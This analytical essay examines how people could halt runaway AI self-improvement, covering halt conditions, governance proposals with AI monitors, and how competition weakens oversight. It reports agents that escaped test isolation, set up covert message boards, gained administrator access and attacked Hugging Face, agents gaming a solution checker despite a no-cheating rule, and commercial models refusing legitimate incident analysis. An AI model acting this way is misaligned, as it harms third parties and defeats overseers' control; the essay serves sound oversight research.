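Programmers can object that nobody understood the whole of a large system even when people wrote all the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team makes this point about its own product, saying that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Claude now writes roughly 90% of that code. Programmers also rely on compilers, which turn their instructions into machine code that hardly anyone reads. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison to suggest that automation could help people oversee more complex work.

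In a large system built by people, someone can usually explain each part, even though no single person understands everything. When something fails, colleagues can find the person who understands it. The comprehension audit requires only this shared knowledge, and a part that nobody could explain would count as a failure. Staff turnover already causes such gaps, and for important systems Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining team about two months to relearn what a departing expert knew. Heavy use of agents could create the same gap without anyone leaving.

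The comparison with compilers is weaker, because a compiler translates instructions by fixed rules that people have tested for years. An agent given a vague request has to decide what the program should do. Someone who doesn't read the code may not know which decisions the agent made.

People can understand a change without reading every line of it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that AI can do much of the reviewing as long as a person is responsible for the decision to release each change. Auditors could test whether that person really took responsibility by asking them what the change does and how it might fail.

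The objection is strongest for the models themselves, because a team could pass an audit of a new training method without knowing why the resulting model acts as it does. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and writes that the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

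## What it takes to stop the process

People can stop a process they don't understand, as long as they control the machines it runs on. Staff who couldn't explain how an AI built its successor could still cancel its jobs. But someone first has to know that there is a reason to cancel them, have the right to do it and accept the loss. The ability to stop runaway self-improvement therefore depends on five conditions:

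| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical means | Someone can cut the process off from its chips | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Authority | Someone may order a halt, and others will carry it out | The people who see the problem can only ask for a halt |
| Warning in time | The evidence reaches that person early enough to matter | A team sees the signs but doesn't pass them on |
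| Willingness | That person accepts the cost | The loss from halting looks larger than the risk |
| A lasting halt | The process stays stopped until someone has fixed the cause | Staff restart it too soon, or it resumes elsewhere |

All five have to hold at once. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of a successful halt would be only 59%. In practice they affect one another. For example, a leader who faces a large loss may ask for more evidence and use up the time gained by an early warning.

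Halts also vary in scope. Staff might cancel one agent's task, pause a training run, suspend all automated research or shut down every copy of a model, including those that serve customers. Larger halts cost more. An early warning can make a halt cheaper as well as quicker, because a smaller one may be enough.

### Control of the data centres

A model's weights do nothing until chips run them, and research at a leading company's pace takes a great many chips. Whoever controls the data centres can cancel the AI's jobs, lock its accounts or, as a last resort, cut the power. A developer that rents its chips shares this control with the data centre's operator, so either can stop the work.

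This control is much less useful if the AI is also running somewhere else. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

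A small rogue deployment could continue a company's research only much more slowly. A training run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take about eight years on 1,000. But the rogue deployment could do other damage, or improve through methods that need less computing power, such as post-training.

Staff can also lose control inside the data centre if agents obtain the administrator rights needed to stop them. Dependence on AI makes a full shutdown harder too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. A company that switched off every copy of its model would lose much of its help with monitoring and debugging while it was trying to find out what had gone wrong.

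### How OpenAI stopped its agents

The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 is a real test of the five conditions, although the OpenAI agents behind it weren't building a successor. They were taking tests of their hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models have, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

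| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After agents cause an outage in a shared system, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, but agents get back online and set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
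| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI could have cancelled the tests at any point in these weeks. But its control was weakening by the end, because the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July.

The warning existed about seven weeks before the tests stopped, but it didn't reach the right people. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Their team closed the security gaps it knew about and happened to erase the board when it rebuilt the system. The tests then resumed, and the agents found new ways to do the same things. The first intervention didn't last because the team had repaired the system without understanding what the agents were doing with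 it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack in the week of 13 July. The company closed the gaps, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. But it could remove the agents only from its own systems, because they were running on OpenAI's machines, and it didn't know which model was behind them. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI stopped the tests.

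The Hugging Face investigation also showed the risk of depending on one kind of AI. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A developer that had just shut down its best model would likewise need another model that it had already checked and could run separately.

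OpenAI did accept delays and expense afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold in mid-August. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Earlier in August, OpenAI had slowed the release of another model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models for this kind of reason.

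Stopping self-improvement would require a broader halt than OpenAI's training pause. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, so researchers could still find improvements to use when the big runs resumed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing assures they will take it. OpenAI paused after a public attack on another company. Its leaders would have less reason to stop a research loop that had sped up without hurting anyone, and competition may make them even less willing.

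OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its monitoring system now pages staff about dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a substantial improvement on the earlier tests, which continued while different teams each had part of the evidence.

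OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No such monitoring was running during these tests. The finding suggests that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the same incident, but it used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

### A hundred agents and an unread complaint box

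In a Google DeepMind experiment that simulated a mathematics conference, a warning appeared within minutes, but nobody in charge was reading it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the experiment in *Import AI 472* (2026). A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post on a public board, message one another and study a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating.

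In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the solutions. That agent's false solutions went into the library, where others learned to exploit the flaw. Over the next 27 minutes, the program accepted the group's solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

Nine of the hundred agents cheated readily, and five more joined in after hesitating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of the five decided the threat of punishment must be a bluff, since cheats' solutions were being accepted. Another 62 agents never noticed. The remaining 24 objected by warning colleagues, refusing to continue or sending complaints to what they believed were the organisers. Nobody saw those complaints until the researchers read them after the run.

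The researchers had the physical means and the authority to stop the experiment, but they didn't get the warning that the objecting agents had. Clark notes that those agents had no authority to formally dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise the cheats. If the false solutions came at an even rate, a person who read the first complaint and stopped the run within ten minutes of the discovery would have prevented about 21 of the 34 false solutions, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have been too slow.

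This was a research simulation, so DeepMind had little reason to keep someone ready to intervene, and the case doesn't show whether a company would accept the losses from a halt. But its setup resembles a risky form of automated research, because an automatic check decided what to accept and later work built on whatever passed. If a developer adopted successor models in this way, stopping the loop would leave the false results in place. Staff would also have to find the last trustworthy version and discard everything built on later ones.

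The objections are encouraging because a company could give agents like these a complaint channel that somebody reads, or let their complaints pause a run. But only about a quarter of the agents objected, and if any agent could pause a run, some pauses would be false alarms.

### When the next model arrives before the decision

Both cases unfolded in minutes or weeks. A halt to a company's main research would probably need meetings, legal advice and perhaps a board vote. Suppose that this takes four weeks, and that AI builds the first successor in 10 weeks, the next in 5 and the one after that in 2.5, with the time continuing to halve:

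| Successor | Time to build | Work begins | Work ends | A decision begun with the work is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 weeks | Week 0 | Week 10 | Week 4 |
| 2nd | 5 weeks | Week 10 | Week 15 | Week 14 |
| 3rd | 2.5 weeks | Week 15 | Week 17.5 | Week 19 |
| 4th | 1.25 weeks | Week 17.5 | Week 18.75 | Week 21.5 |

If leaders notice a problem when the AI starts building its first or second successor, they can stop the work before that model is finished. From the third successor on, the leaders take longer to decide than the AI takes to build the model. By the time they decide whether to stop the third successor, in week 19, the AI has finished the fourth and is working on the fifth. To stop the third in time, they would have to start deciding by the middle of week 14, before the AI began building it.

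The halving is an assumption chosen to make the problem easy to see. Chan and colleagues estimate in their supplement that, if AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If successors followed that pattern, the first five would take 10, 7.6, 5.8, 4.4 and 3.3 weeks. The fifth would be the first to take less time than the decision, and the AI would begin it around week 28 instead of week 15. A doubling of software quality isn't the same as a new model, so this calculation shows only how much the timing depends on how quickly development speeds up.

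The 76% is based on uncertain estimates of r, the number that determines whether progress speeds up (above 1) or slows down (below 1). The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the areas the 90% interval extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high because they use data from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips.

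Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if the central estimates held and nothing else slowed it. During a decision that took four weeks, AI would then advance as much as it would in 40 weeks at today's pace.

Long training runs could leave time for a decision to stop the process. The largest runs now take three months or more, and if every successor needed one, a decision that took four weeks would always be made before the next model was finished. But a developer may be able to improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, or make training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

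Even if training is fast, a developer can slow the process by requiring a person to approve each successor before the AI may use it to build the next. A four-week review would add four weeks to each generation, so no generation could take less than four weeks. In the example, the first four successors would take 14, 9, 6.5 and 5.25 weeks, or almost 35 weeks in total instead of almost 19.

With this rule, a slow decision delays the AI instead of letting it get ahead of the reviewer. But the rule works only if the loop can't continue without an answer and the reviewer uses the time to examine the model. A manager who signs after an hour delays the loop by only an hour. The company could also make larger changes in each generation, which would give the reviewer fewer models to approve but more to understand each time.

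### Speed limits and a way to pause research

Chan and colleagues propose government measures that would support several of the five conditions. GovAI published their paper in September 2026, and its authors are an unusually broad group for such a proposal. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

They suggest that governments improve the warning by requiring AI companies to report standard measures of automation and progress to officials and outside auditors. Independent evaluators could also test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. The reports would cover how the company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which researchers need to know to estimate r. Better estimates would help leaders judge how much time they have to decide.

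The paper also suggests conditions for continuing, such as adequate monitoring of automated research, and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary calls these limits a "speed limit". Such a limit could leave enough time to decide on a halt before the next generation of AI is developed.

The speed is difficult to measure. Estimates like METR's for Anthropic are so uncertain that a company could dispute almost any finding that it had slightly exceeded a limit of two, and by the time anyone confirmed a doubling, the extra progress would already have happened. A regulator could instead limit things it can count beforehand, such as the number of successors a company may adopt in a year or the chips it may assign to automated research. These limits would be easier to enforce but cruder, because better software could still produce more progress from the same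 chips.

Chan and colleagues want companies and data centre operators to develop ways to pause specific research jobs in an emergency. An operator could then stop the research without cutting power to the whole site, which would also cut off customers. The operator would need to know which jobs were automated research, and at present usually only the developer knows that. Its staff would have to label the jobs honestly, or an auditor would have to check them.

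The paper acknowledges two drawbacks. A badly designed power to halt research could let a government slow down every company except its favourite, and delay would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. A short halt after a false alarm would only briefly delay the company's work and those benefits, while a failure to stop a dangerous process could be impossible to undo. This favours requiring less evidence for short halts. It is a much weaker argument for long ones, for which a government would need better evidence and some protection against abuse.

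### Many can freeze, few can release

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discusses in more detail who should decide. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) argue in *How to govern self-improving AI* that a general halt to development would require agreement from every leading developer in every major country, plus a way to verify it. They do not expect such an agreement and propose a structure for overseeing self-improvement if it happens.

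In their plan, the AI doing the research could act only through a single gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software, not an AI model. It would record every action, allow only types of action people had approved in advance, and be able to stop the AI at any time. Before a project began, human researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could then run at full speed, but actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains or tests the next model, would need a written case and a person's approval.

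Two AI monitors would watch the research. The first, from the same company as the research model, would check every action. This monitor might share the research model's blind spots or even cooperate with it, so a second monitor from a different company would have to approve any action that wasn't routine and would check a sample of the rest. The second monitor would report to an outside review panel, which could go to a government body without asking the developer's board.

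Any single monitor could freeze a run, but only a person on the outside panel could release it. Nobody at the company could overrule a freeze. A person would also have to approve creating or adopting every successor, so the loop would wait for that approval, as in the example above.

These rules directly address the failures at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI repaired the shared system and resumed the tests within days. Under the plan, an outsider would have had to agree before the tests could restart after a freeze, and might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Asking would have helped only if the team that saw the signs in May had answered, or if those signs had been in the gateway's records.

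Ginns and colleagues, who designed the structure, tested it on paper against five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in experiments. It stopped three of them before they took effect. This is a useful check of the design, but a real test would also show how often the monitors froze harmless work.

False alarms matter so much because they can far outnumber real ones, even when a monitor rarely freezes harmless tasks. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a week, of which five are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly freezes 0.5% of the harmless ones. The panel then gets about 50 false alarms and four or five real ones a week, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

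False alarms cost the company little if each one freezes only one agent's task. But if each one stops a training run on 100,000 chips for two hours, and an hour on one chip costs $2, the false alarms cost $20 million a week. The company would then have a strong reason to make the monitors less sensitive. The panel would also have to handle seven or eight alarms a day, and its members might start to release runs without looking closely. The plan would therefore work better if monitors could freeze single tasks freely but needed stronger evidence to stop a whole training run.

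Getting the developer's consent is an even bigger obstacle. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the second monitor requires a company that is willing, or legally obliged, to accept it. A developer would have to let another company's model, quite possibly a competitor's, examine its most valuable research. It might prefer a monitor from a non-competitor, but few non-competitors may have models capable enough to follow the work. No current law requires a developer to accept either monitor or to give an outside panel the final say.

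### Fire drills

A company could practise a halt without waiting for a law. In the research agenda it published in May for its Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads, Anthropic (2026) asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, this would be a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis to test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, and that schedule would leave little time to practise.

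The agenda raises the fire drill as a question, without laying out a procedure. A useful drill could start with an ambiguous alert at an inconvenient time and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can order a halt. The organisers might make that person unreachable, or split the evidence between two teams, as happened by accident at OpenAI. After the halt, they could have a manager ask for permission to restart and see who has to agree. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms, so participants get used to stopping without being certain.

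Drills could shorten the decision, but this helps only up to a point. In the example where building times halve, the third successor is the first that takes less time to build than a four-week decision. Cutting the decision to one week moves this point to the fifth successor, but that gains less than four weeks because the later generations are so short. A faster decision is valuable, but a company that expected such an acceleration would still need a rule that makes each successor wait for approval.

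A tabletop exercise leaves the machines running, so it can't show whether the off switch works. To test that, staff would have to stop a real training run and restart it. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 chips for an hour would cost about $200,000, which a leading developer could afford. Willingness to stop is the hardest condition to rehearse, because leaders who order a halt in a drill don't lose a product launch or fall behind a competitor. They may choose differently when a halt would have those consequences.

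## How competition weakens oversight

Company leaders considering a halt also have to consider what rivals would do in the meantime. Joe Benton, formerly on a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that many safety researchers want to do what is right but feel their companies are "trapped in a race", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

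The argument that competition weakens oversight goes like this:

1. A lead over rivals is valuable.
2. Checking AI research takes time, which eats into the lead.
3. No company can confirm that its rivals are doing the same checks.
4. Each company therefore cuts its checks, even if all of them would be better off if everyone checked.

### What a six-week lead is worth

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half the lead.

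The value of those weeks depends on how fast research is moving. If software efficiency doubles every 24 weeks, a company that is six weeks ahead has software about 19% more efficient than its rival's. If efficiency doubles every six weeks, the same lead makes its software twice as efficient. A company would therefore lose the most by pausing when research was moving fastest, which is also when the research would most need checking.

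Investors may add to the pressure. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure. But it also reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. That gives no sign that investors reacted badly to the delay, though one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell what they thought of it.

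### What checking costs, and what skipping costs

Checks take staff as well as time. According to Constantin, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

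Skipping a check can also slow a developer down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Competition is most likely to make companies skip checks against rare disasters. Suppose a check takes three days and a serious incident stops training for 14. The check saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than about 21 percentage points, and even a selfish company in a race would do a check that met this threshold. But if the check lowers the chance by only one in a thousand, it prevents an average of 20 minutes of stoppage, and only a company that cares about the harm itself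 would take three days to do it.

### What rivals can see

In an essay about its progress towards self-improving AI, Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos because they use general-purpose equipment. A company that secretly kept training while others paused might take the lead.

Rivals can see one another's releases and, roughly, how many chips each has, but not whether anyone read an agent's code before adopting it. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its delay. Competitors can test the improved Gemini, but those tests won't show how closely Google's staff supervised the AI that helped build it.

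However, two rivals can learn something about each other through a shared evaluator. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI. It could in principle tell each company whether the other had kept a promise, without revealing any research methods. Both companies would have to consent, and the arrangement would not cover any developer that METR didn't visit.

### A game for two companies

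A simple game shows when competition weakens oversight. Two companies each decide whether to check their research. If both check, each gets 3 points, and if both skip the checks, each gets 2. If only one skips them, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

A company scores higher by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival checks, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. Both companies therefore skip and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had checked.

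Now suppose that each company that skips adds a chance of a disaster that would cost both companies 10 points. Company A's average score then depends on how large that chance is:

| What the companies do | No risk | 5% for each company that skips | 30% for each company that skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A skips, B checks | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| A checks, B skips | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
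| Both skip | 2 | 1 | −4 |

At 5%, a company still does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, and the companies end up with 1 point each. At 30%, it does better by checking, whatever its rival does. Skipping always gains a company 1 point but adds the chance of losing 10, so the expected gain and loss are equal at 10%. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous the companies believe skipping is, as well as on their rivalry.

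A risk that is acceptable to a company can be far too high for everyone else, because the companies' points don't include the public's losses. If the public would also lose 1,000 points in a disaster, a company that skips at a risk of 5% gains half a point on average and imposes an average loss of 50 points on the public.

The company that worries least about risk may determine how fast the others move. Suppose skipping a check carries a 15% risk, and companies skip it when they estimate the risk at under 10%. If their estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, about one company in six will skip the check, even though all of them should do it. Among five companies that estimate the risk independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will skip it.

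Companies also face the choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose they play the game every month, without any risk of disaster, and value each month's points at 90% of the previous month's. Each checks until it discovers that the other has skipped, and then skips for good. A company that secretly skips gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out, and loses 1 point a month afterwards. With these numbers, the company comes out ahead if its rival takes seven months to find out, but not if it takes six.

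Faster discovery can therefore keep companies honest without anyone having to punish them. The public might also have to wait about seven months to read about a new internal model in Anthropic's risk reports. But repeated interaction offers no protection if a company expects to win the race outright before its rival can respond.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written this logic into their safety policies. In October 2025 GovAI drew attention to terms that let a company relax its safeguards when rivals don't hold back.

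OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is looser, because the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

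Anthropic has moved in the same direction, replacing its original pause commitment with promises that depend partly on what rivals do. In its essay, Anthropic warns that slowing down alone could make everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for self-improvement. If criminals can already get help from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by withholding its own. But if one company runs an unsupervised research loop, a second such loop adds another chance of losing control, just as a second company that skips adds to the risk in the game. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to supervise its own AI research less.

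Conditional promises can also fail through misunderstanding. Suppose two careful companies each have a 5% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has stopped checking. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within a year is about 71%. OpenAI's requirement to confirm what a rival has done reduces this danger, but confirmation is hard when the rival's work is internal.

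### Is less oversight the plan anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic have openly said that they want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. Piper argues that this will necessarily mean less human oversight and that the public has misunderstood the companies' intentions, since many people would expect them to increase oversight after the attack on Hugging Face.

Piper supports this with the companies' own statements. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the growth is partly due to a very low starting point, but OpenAI is clearly moving in the direction Piper describes. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that he had a "strong expectation" that the pace could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. Piper says this is the plan for next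 spring, although OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

The companies have announced a plan to automate research, but not to reduce oversight. Piper infers from the limits of human attention that oversight will decline. This inference is reasonable if agents' work grows faster than people's ability to check it, as has already happened with code review at Anthropic. It would be weaker if companies let agents do only as much work as people could follow.

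Both companies have since said they want people to stay in control. Four days after Piper's article appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These are statements of intent, and neither company has given up its plans to automate research.

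Competition can't fully explain those plans. A company without rivals would still want to automate its most expensive work, though it could more easily wait for its reviewers to catch up. Some staff may also want to hand over control. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea that Amodei has rejected.

### A race to the top

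Amodei's main reply to the competition argument is that companies also compete to be trusted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the game, this would be like adding points for checking, and one extra point would cancel out the gain from skipping.

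There is some evidence that competition weakens oversight. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI's later agreements with evaluators fell short of that promise.

Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence does not justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can encourage better practices without being in first place.

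OpenAI argues in its essay that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A single developer would be under less pressure to hurry, but it would have no rival to expose its failures or offer an alternative. This favours binding all competitors by rules rather than having only one developer.

### Anthropic's offer to slow down

By June 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can build such an arrangement, but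 says similar regimes took decades.

The offer addresses the problem in the game, because neither company would have to check alone. But nobody can accept the offer until someone can verify a pause, so Anthropic gives up nothing by making it.

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

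- Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verification, and Anthropic committed to that step alone. The other two steps need agreement from rivals and governments. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

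### How much a 14-day wait would buy

Anthropic gives something up under the November commitments whether or not rivals copy them. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that the 14-day wait prevents the "tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the new model first. Reece thinks the wait would be effective.

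Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

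Even the 12 weeks may be an overestimate, because the rule as Amodei words it restricts only the new model, so the previous one could continue the research during the wait. But a full 14-day stop, like any fixed review period, would matter more as the loop sped up.

An evaluator with access to Anthropic's usage logs could probably check whether anyone had used the new model for research too early. The two judgements that start the waiting period would be harder to check, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when a model's training is finished. A law could define both. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed legislation would let a regulator extend the initial 60 to 90 days.

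OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how quickly it improves. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. To enforce a limit, they would need a common measure. InfoQ reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score.

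Outsiders could compute a model's perplexity without learning how the company trained it, if they tested every model on the same unseen text. But perplexity mostly reflects pre-training. A company could use post-training to make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity, so the company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its research sped up.

### Who gains from a slowdown

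Critics suspect that the companies want to protect their own position. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Mills (2026) reported a similar complaint in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, that the proposed rules would help established companies against smaller rivals. Users quoted by InfoQ accused both companies of trying to become protected monopolies before they had to face Google, open models or China.

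Amodei's September essay gives this suspicion some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. The suspicion doesn't apply to a six-week delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, because its rivals can use that time to catch up. The leader's self-interest is a good reason to have someone else set a common limit, but it doesn't show that such a limit would be bad for the public.

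### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. A company may slow down by itself, but an agreement with its rivals is legally riskier, even if its purpose is safety.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit could complicate efforts to get companies to encourage one another to show restraint, since a public promise to match a rival's restraint could become evidence against both.

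Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Constantin points out that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. Mills reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. As described, the bill would help companies warn one another about an attack, but it wouldn't clearly let them agree on a waiting period. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

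A waiver would let companies negotiate, but they still wouldn't know whether a rival was keeping the agreement. If Congress required the same waiting period from every developer, the companies wouldn't need an agreement. Auditors could then report violations to the government, and rivals wouldn't have to exchange commercial secrets.

### Calls from staff, campaigners and governments

Support for slowing down goes well beyond company leaders. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. The number of signatures suggests that many insiders would welcome a common limit, though signing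 doesn't commit their employers to one.

On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

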